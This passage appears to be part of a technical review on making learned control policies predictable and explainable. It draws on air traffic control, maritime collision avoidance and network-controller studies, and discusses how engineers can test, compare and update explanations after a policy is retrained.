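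The first system planned ground delays for flights a day ahead so that no part of the airspace became too busy. A decision tree that copied the policy was used to generate reasons for and against each delay. Staff found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach. They said they would not consult the step-by-step detail during operations, though it could be useful for training and certification. They also wanted to see how a solution would affect each sector, including how much delay it would save.

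The second system resolved conflicts in live simulations. Every 30 seconds, it could change an aircraft's altitude, course or speed, or send it directly to a later point on its route. Because controllers would have little time to read, it gave no separate explanation of its reasoning. It listed each conflict, its severity and a ranking of possible instructions. Controllers preferred to see one solution, with others available on request. They mainly wanted to know which flights were involved, how much time was left, how close the aircraft would come, what to do, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route.

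Valle and colleagues conclude that people need detailed explanations mainly in training, and that participants stopped looking for more once they understood the system's approach. During operations, participants cared more about whether the solutions worked and what effects they would have. This fits EASA's advice that users should learn how a system behaves before they work with it. But the study did not compare controllers who had received explanations in training with controllers who had not, so it can't show that such training helps them anticipate what the system will do.

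Controllers in TAPAS tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen themselves, as long as the conflict was resolved. Controllers in MAHALO, where a small change took only a few clicks, often adjusted such solutions. When the TAPAS researchers made the fully automatic version malfunction, controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this from experienced staff, but the controllers feared they would lose the skills to do this if they spent years only monitoring a system. The TAPAS evidence comes from questionnaires, discussions and researchers watching over controllers' shoulders.

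### Recent work in air traffic control

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends displays that let people predict an automated system's future actions with reasonable accuracy, and warns that people in fast-moving work may not have time to recover from a surprise. But no study of controllers, pilots or ship officers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored them on predicting a system's next action.

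In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Bluebird researchers Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules built from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient plans for all the aircraft together. Bluebird has also trained a reinforcement-learning agent, but this study did not include it.

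For each selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. This helped controllers find faults. Hawk, for example, treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers considered negligible. In another case they expected Hawk to let an aircraft resume its own navigation, but it kept giving the aircraft headings. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one said. A study could score such predictions against what Hawk did, but Procter and colleagues report only the controllers' comments.

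Falcon also displayed its plans, so controllers could read its intended actions instead of predicting them. They found this useful but said there was a lot to interpret. Falcon may also revise the plans of aircraft already in the sector when a new one enters. To anticipate these revisions, a controller would need to know how Falcon plans, as well as what it currently plans.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) explains a learned policy but does not test the explanation on controllers. The policy steers one aircraft around a fixed no-fly zone by turning it 5° left or right, or keeping its heading. A chart shows how sensitive the highest action score, max Q(s, a), is to each input.

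That sensitivity can mislead someone who wants to know when the action will change. A change depends on how each input affects the difference between the two highest scores. An input that raises all the scores equally would look important on the chart but could never change the action. The chart also shows high importance for the position of the no-fly zone, which never moves.

### Ship officers and students at sea

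Ship officers face a similar task, usually with more time. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced officers a planner's proposed manoeuvre beside the original route and one alternative. The planner gives every possible route a total cost, which includes collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules and changes of course. The explanation names the cost that the proposal reduces most compared with the alternative. For example, if the proposed turn has a collision cost of 2 and the original route has 10, the display might compare how close the ships would pass on each.

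Unlike a counterfactual example, this compares two manoeuvres in the same traffic.

Officers rated the explanations as useful, particularly the comparison with an alternative, but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels. The study had no condition without explanations, and officers could pause and rewind the videos.

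Two larger projects tested people's situational awareness as well as their opinions. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, gave nautical students and licensed navigators displays with different layers of information. They measured awareness with the standard procedure that the Minecraft study adapted. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decisions.

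In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision avoidance system. The thesis that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the amount of information about the system's reasoning affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Situation awareness includes expectations about the surrounding ships, so a navigator could score well without being able to predict the system's next manoeuvre.

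Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured whether people followed advice. Psychology students steered a simulated ship with an aid that recommended the right direction in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. They followed it more often than participants in an earlier study, and steered more safely. But the earlier aid did not consider the navigation rules, so the students may have done better because the new advice was more familiar. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit.

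### What participants rated and what researchers measured

| Study | Participants rated or described | Researchers measured or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues (MAHALO) | Agreement, similarity to own solution, understanding, workload | Acceptance, response time, change in planned separation |
| Hurter and colleagues (ARTIMATION) | Understanding, clarity, trust, willingness to use | Brain activity and skin response |
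| Valle and colleagues (TAPAS) | Awareness, workload, views on the system | How staff used the system and handled malfunctions |
| Procter and colleagues | Comments made while watching | None |
| Jose and colleagues | Usefulness, sufficiency, effect on reaction speed, preference | Accepted and declined manoeuvres |
| Madsen and colleagues | Satisfaction and preferred layers | Answers to questions about the situation |
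| Pharmer and colleagues | Trust | Advice followed, distance between ships |

Even the measurements in the right-hand column can differ from what people say. Pharmer and colleagues found a fairly weak correlation between how much students trusted the aid and how often they followed it.

Acceptance is also a poor measure of anticipation. One controller may accept every advisory and be surprised by each one. Another may know that the system always leaves 10.5 nautical miles, expect each turn, and reduce it every time, which would give a lower acceptance score. MAHALO's simulator already paused for ratings after each response. The researchers could also have paused it shortly before some advisories, and at similar moments when none was due, to ask controllers whether the system was about to act, which aircraft it would turn and in which direction.

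## Which formats engineers use, and keeping them current

Controllers in these projects mostly wanted to see one solution and little else. Engineers, by contrast, need explanations to find faults, compare two versions of a policy, set limits on what a policy may do, and gather evidence for certification.

Surveys and interviews can show which formats engineers choose for this work. The TAPAS discussions came close to providing such evidence, as ENAIRE's staff said that step-by-step detail could be useful for training and certification. When researchers repair a policy with their own tool, they show only that experts can use the format for that task. Their opinion that an explanation is clear is even weaker evidence. For tools that explain network controllers, most of the evidence comes from the tools' developers.

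### Finding a fault in a video player

Online video arrives in chunks a few seconds long, and a controller in the viewer's browser picks the quality of each chunk. Pensieve is a learned controller that chooses among six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Its inputs include recent download speeds and the amount of video waiting in the buffer. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, copied it into a decision tree with a tool called Metis:

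1. Pensieve chooses bitrates under recorded network conditions, and Metis stores each state and choice. It repeats this in a loop much like VIPER's.
2. Metis resamples the data with VIPER's weights, which favour states such as a nearly empty buffer.
3. Metis fits a tree, which can have as many as 1,000 leaves, and prunes it to 200. Pruning cost less than 0.6% of the score for viewing quality.

The first two levels of the tree sort states by the bitrate of the previous chunk, unlike earlier hand-written controllers. Meng and colleagues therefore changed Pensieve's network so that this bitrate fed directly into the output layer. After retraining, the viewing score on test data was 5.1% higher on average.

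They also noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps, so they ran it on links with fixed speeds. On a 3,000 kbps link, the best choice is always 2,850 kbps, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps. The tree copied this fault.

The tree did little to reveal the fault. Counting Pensieve's choices exposed it, as other researchers had already reported, and tests on fixed-speed links confirmed it. Varying only the link speed is like drawing a boundary map with one axis, and is probably the quickest way to investigate a suspicious count.

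The tree was more useful for the repair. Meng and colleagues added examples of the neglected bitrates until each made up about 1% of the data, then refitted the tree. The refitted tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average. This repairs the player only if the tree replaces the Pensieve network, which still has the fault.

Engineers may also adopt a tree because it loads or runs faster than the original, so they aren't necessarily using it as an explanation. Loading Pensieve's network added 9.36 seconds to the time a web page took to open, while the tree added 0.06 seconds. In a data centre, a tree copied from a traffic scheduler called AuTO made decisions about 27 times faster than the original.

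### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions of a policy, an engineer needs a summary of each that is short enough to put side by side. Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SYMBXRL*, produce such summaries for policies that manage mobile networks. Their tool works like this:

1. The engineer chooses which variables to describe.
2. As data arrive, the program estimates the quartiles of each variable, the three values that divide its readings into four equal groups.
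3. The program turns each number into a symbol that gives its direction of change and its quartile. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has risen and is in the top quarter of its range so far.
4. The program counts the symbols and draws a graph of the policy's actions. Each node is a symbolic action, and each arrow shows how often one action follows another.

Duttagupta and colleagues used these graphs to compare two policies, trained with different algorithms, for a base station that serves seven users. For one group of users, the first policy scheduled as many as possible 58% of the time, and after doing so it repeated the action 90% of the time. The second policy moved among several actions, often going from few users to many and then back to a moderate number. An engineer could see this difference from the graphs without reading thousands of logged decisions.

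The symbols can also show when a change to the reward has had little effect. In another task, a policy divided radio capacity among three kinds of traffic. The reward favoured high throughput in one version and delay-sensitive traffic in the other. The second version kept the queue for delay-sensitive traffic only slightly shorter than the first did. Duttagupta and colleagues concluded that adjusting the reward weights was not enough.

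The graphs for the capacity-sharing policy have at most 180 nodes, compared with 31,752 for an earlier method that keeps the raw numbers. But Duttagupta and colleagues judged the graphs' clarity through their own qualitative analysis and did not measure whether engineers compare versions more accurately with them.

### What a quartile hides

The graphs are small because each symbol covers a range of values, but a decision boundary may lie inside that range. Suppose the quartiles of the gap in the driving example are 20, 35 and 60 m. The car closes the gap at 5 m/s, and the lane on its left is free. The symbol is dec(gap, Q2) for the three seconds the gap takes to shrink from 35 to 20 m. The policy keeps its lane for the first second, then changes lane at 30 m. The symbol for the gap is the same before and after the switch, so the graph doesn't show exactly where the policy switches.

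The graph would still show that the car often switches from keeping its lane to changing lanes. That could be enough to compare two versions, but not for an operator to predict when the car will change lanes.

The quartiles also change as new data arrive. After a week of dense traffic, Q2 might run from 12 to 22 m, so the same symbol would refer to different gaps. Even inc(users, Q4) is easy to misread. Duttagupta and colleagues describe it as a significant increase, but under their definition a rise from 61 to 62 users would count if both numbers were in the top quarter.

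They acknowledge that the symbols can lose detail and suggest that a well-defined goal for the explanation limits the loss. For quantities with a fixed range, their tool uses categories with adjustable limits, so an engineer could set one of those limits at the decision boundary. For the driving policy, the categories "d − 3v below 15 m" and "d − 3v at least 15 m" preserve the switching point exactly. But the engineer has to find the boundary first, so the symbols can't replace a policy slice or a search by halving.

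### Setting limits and overruling the policy

Engineers sometimes have to overrule a policy, for instance to keep traffic off a link or stop serving one user. An explanation can help by showing which alternatives would do the least harm.

With SYMBXRL, the engineer writes a restriction in the same symbols as the explanation, such as notSchedule(user 6). The program searches for similar past states in which the policy left that user out, then picks the action that earned the most reward. When Duttagupta and colleagues enforced this rule for about 500 steps, the total reward rose above that of the unrestricted policy. The total reward fell when they instead deleted user 6 from the policy's choices.

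The program can also replace actions just to raise the reward. In ten test runs, this raised the median total reward by 11.76%. Duttagupta and colleagues report a gain of 0.07% for Metis and treat this as a weakness. But Metis copies a policy, and a perfect copy would gain nothing, so the comparison does not show which explanation is better.

Steering also makes the original explanation outdated. The steered system left out one whole group of users 13.2% more often. A graph of the original policy would no longer describe what the base station does, so the engineer would have to draw a new one from the steered actions.

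Metis takes a different approach to systems that plan for a whole network. One of these, RouteNet, chooses the path that each flow of data takes. Metis gives every pairing of a path e and a link v a weight W between 0 and 1, then looks for the weights that minimise

D + λ₁ Σ W + λ₂ H(W).

D measures how much RouteNet's decisions change when Metis scales its inputs by these weights. The sum keeps the number of important pairings small. H is the entropy, which is lowest when every weight is close to 0 or 1. The engineer sets how much each aim counts with λ₁ and λ₂. A weight stays high only where the choice of link mattered to the routing.

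Suppose an engineer has to move a flow off its path and can choose between two detours that leave the path at different points. If the original choice of link has a weight of 0.8 at the first point and 0.3 at the second, the second detour is probably faster because it reverses a less important choice. Meng and colleagues checked this rule on 750 pairs of detours. It held for 72% of them, and another 19% came very close. The weights help engineers choose a detour but do not predict which path RouteNet will choose next.

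Meng and colleagues accept that such interpretations can be wrong but expect people to spot the rare mistakes easily because the interpretations are short. They did not test this expectation, and the students who read language-model explanations of search and rescue agents could not reliably spot false statements.

### Errors that experts did not mind

Engineers also have to decide which errors are worth repairing. In *DeepSafe* (2017), Gopinath, Katz and colleagues looked for errors in one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They sorted about 2.7 million states into clusters whose members all had the same correct advisory, then shrank each cluster to avoid its edges. A verification program tried to prove that the network gives the correct advisory everywhere inside each of the 40 densest clusters. It succeeded for 18 and found exceptions in 6.

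The network's developers supplied a test to identify exceptions that were likely to be real errors. To pass, an exception had to have the same relative heading and both speeds as nearby states that the network got right. Exceptions in four clusters passed. ACAS Xu experts confirmed that these were errors, but considered them small-range or border cases that were not interesting or crucial enough. The errors included cases where the network advised a strong left turn when the correct advisory was a strong right turn.

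This makes sense if a left turn and a right turn are almost equally safe near the border between them. Gopinath and colleagues similarly avoided the edges of clusters because a different advisory there is probably acceptable. A pilot or controller could still be surprised when the aircraft turns the other way.

The experts judged a handful of cases and gave no threshold below which an error stops mattering. To set one, an engineer can record how far each disagreement lies from the nearest boundary, how much it shifts the time of the switch, and whether it changes the manoeuvre. In the driving example, a network that acts at 29.5 m instead of 30 m is a tenth of a second late at 5 m/s, which hardly matters. If the car also brakes in a half-metre range of gaps around 60 m, that error deserves attention, because nobody would expect braking there.

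### Evidence for certification

Certification requires statements that hold throughout a region, not just at tested points. The proofs for the 18 clusters establish such statements, but they came from a proof-of-concept program and don't cover the areas between clusters, where most changes of advisory occur.

The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* covers explanations for developers and investigators ("Development & post-ops AI explainability") under AI assurance, and explanations for end users ("AI operational explainability") under human factors. Mehmeti and colleagues describe another audience in EASA's approach, the people responsible for governance and maintenance.

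In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still describes the third issue as a proposal. The paper also lists detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA proposed in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA asks for a level of explanation that suits the safety and operational context. It suggests that authorities ask whether the validation evidence covers edge cases and how the applicant handles explanations, alerts and training.

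The paper recommends no particular format. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification, also leaves the choice open, listing numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive forms. The applicant therefore has to argue that the chosen format suits its audience. For operators, a test of whether they can predict what the policy will do would support that argument.

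### Answers from a language model

With a language model, engineers can ask questions in ordinary words instead of choosing a format. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a tool and tried it on a policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. One language model chooses an analysis program for each question, and another explains the results. If a question needs new code, a third model writes it, a fourth checks that it does what the user asked, and a fifth diagnoses errors so that the third can try again.

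The tool can estimate which inputs influenced an action and what rewards should follow. It can also simulate what would have happened if the pumps had run differently. For instance, a user can ask for more conservative control. The program then calculates each new voltage as

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (policy's voltage − last new voltage),

with α set to 0.3, for example. If the policy raises a pump from 2 to 5 volts and holds it there, the conservative version goes to 2.9 volts and then to 3.53.

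Kim and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, but it changes the action and simulates the consequences, whereas the counterfactual examples described earlier show which change in the state would make the policy choose a different action. Kim and colleagues leave explanations of the whole policy to future work.

In tests with 90 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right type of analysis 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples. That figure measures how well the model interpreted the questions, not whether its answers matched the policy. The built-in checker doesn't test that either, because it compares new code with the user's request. Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations themselves and ran no user study. Newer models would probably choose the analysis more reliably, but someone would still have to check the answers.

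An engineer can turn each answer from an explanation tool into a claim that a program can test. For example, the tool might output, "The car brakes when the gap is below 30 m and the left lane is occupied."

1. Define the vague words. Here "occupied" could mean that the gap in the left lane is less than 25 m.
2. Run the policy on states that the claim covers. With gaps spread evenly from 0 to 30 m and closing speeds from 0 to 8 m/s, the car brakes in 84% of them.
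3. Collect states in which the policy brakes and count how many the claim covers. With the same range of speeds, it covers 94%.
4. Test states on either side of the stated limit. At 2 m/s the car carries on at 29 m, and at 8 m/s it brakes at 31 m. These exceptions show that the answer has left out the closing speed.

Both percentages are necessary. For example, the claim "the car brakes when the gap is below 5 m and the left lane is occupied" is always true but covers only 19% of braking states. A tool could run these tests automatically and show both percentages and the clearest exceptions beside each answer.

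### When retraining changes the policy

Retraining a policy can make even a carefully checked explanation false. For example, the driving policy might act when the gap falls below 15 + 3v before retraining, but below 15 + 4v afterward.

| Closing speed | Old limit | New limit | How much earlier the car acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 21 m | 23 m | 1 second |
| 5 m/s | 30 m | 35 m | 1 second |
| 8 m/s | 39 m | 47 m | 1 second |

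For gaps up to 100 m and speeds up to 8 m/s, the old rule still gives the right answer in 96% of states. Near-boundary fidelity shows the problem more clearly: within 6 m of the new limit, the old rule is right in only 69% of states. Anyone who relies on the old rule will expect every switch one second too late. In this case, operators need to learn only that the car now acts one second earlier.

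People may also assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people could tell if an update had helped. The researchers analysed data from 280 people recruited online, who watched an agent cross a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants knew the points for each ball and the penalty for lava. In each of five rounds they corrected the agent's moves, and the program proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

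One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board where its members had given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

| Result | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
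|---|---|---|
| Right choice after a harmful update, judged over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Right choice after a helpful update, judged on the board with the corrections | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the explanation | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the same board again accepted more than half of the harmful updates. Those who saw the largest difference rejected most of the harmful updates, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. Seeing the same board again was better for judging whether the update had helped on that board, so an engineer might show both.

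The group that received only a notice is a weak comparison because its members had to accept every update. Its score is the share of updates that helped, 65% over the 18 boards. Solomon and colleagues also needed the points formula to find the board with the largest difference. A single striking board could mislead people if an update helped there but did harm in most other places.

Participants judged whether the agent had improved but did not predict its actions. A driver might correctly believe that an update has made a car safer and still not know when it will brake. To help people anticipate what a policy will do, engineers should choose scenes by how much the update changes the action or its timing, not the score.

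### Updating an explanation

An engineer could handle each update like this:

1. **Record the version.** Every tree, map and set of test results should state which version of the whole running system it describes, including any steering rules.
2. **Run both versions on the same states.** These should include recorded traffic, states near the old and new boundaries, and random states from the whole operating range. The random states may reveal a new patch far from any known boundary.
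3. **Repeat the near-boundary checks.** The engineer scores the existing explanation against the new policy and converts its errors into seconds. In the example, the results are 69% and one second.
4. **Rebuild the explanation if the errors exceed a limit set in advance.** Metis converted Pensieve and AuTO into trees in less than 40 seconds each, so computing time is rarely an obstacle. However, a refitted tree may ask different questions even where the policy has barely changed. If moving the limits in the old tree works equally well, people have less to relearn.
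5. **Show only the regions that changed.** On a map, the engineer can grey out states where both versions agree and label the rest with the old and new actions. Paired clips can show the largest changes in timing or manoeuvre, with a note on how often such situations occur.
6. **Retest the users.** Some scenes should come from the changed regions and some from outside them. Another group should receive only a notice of the update, to show whether the new explanation helps.

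The retest should include people who learned the old version, because their mistakes show what they still need to learn. For example, at 5 m/s with a gap of 33 m, the old version carries on but the new one acts, so someone who answers "carry on" is still using the old rule. At 45 m both versions carry on, so someone who answers "act" has learned that the new version is more cautious but not by how much.
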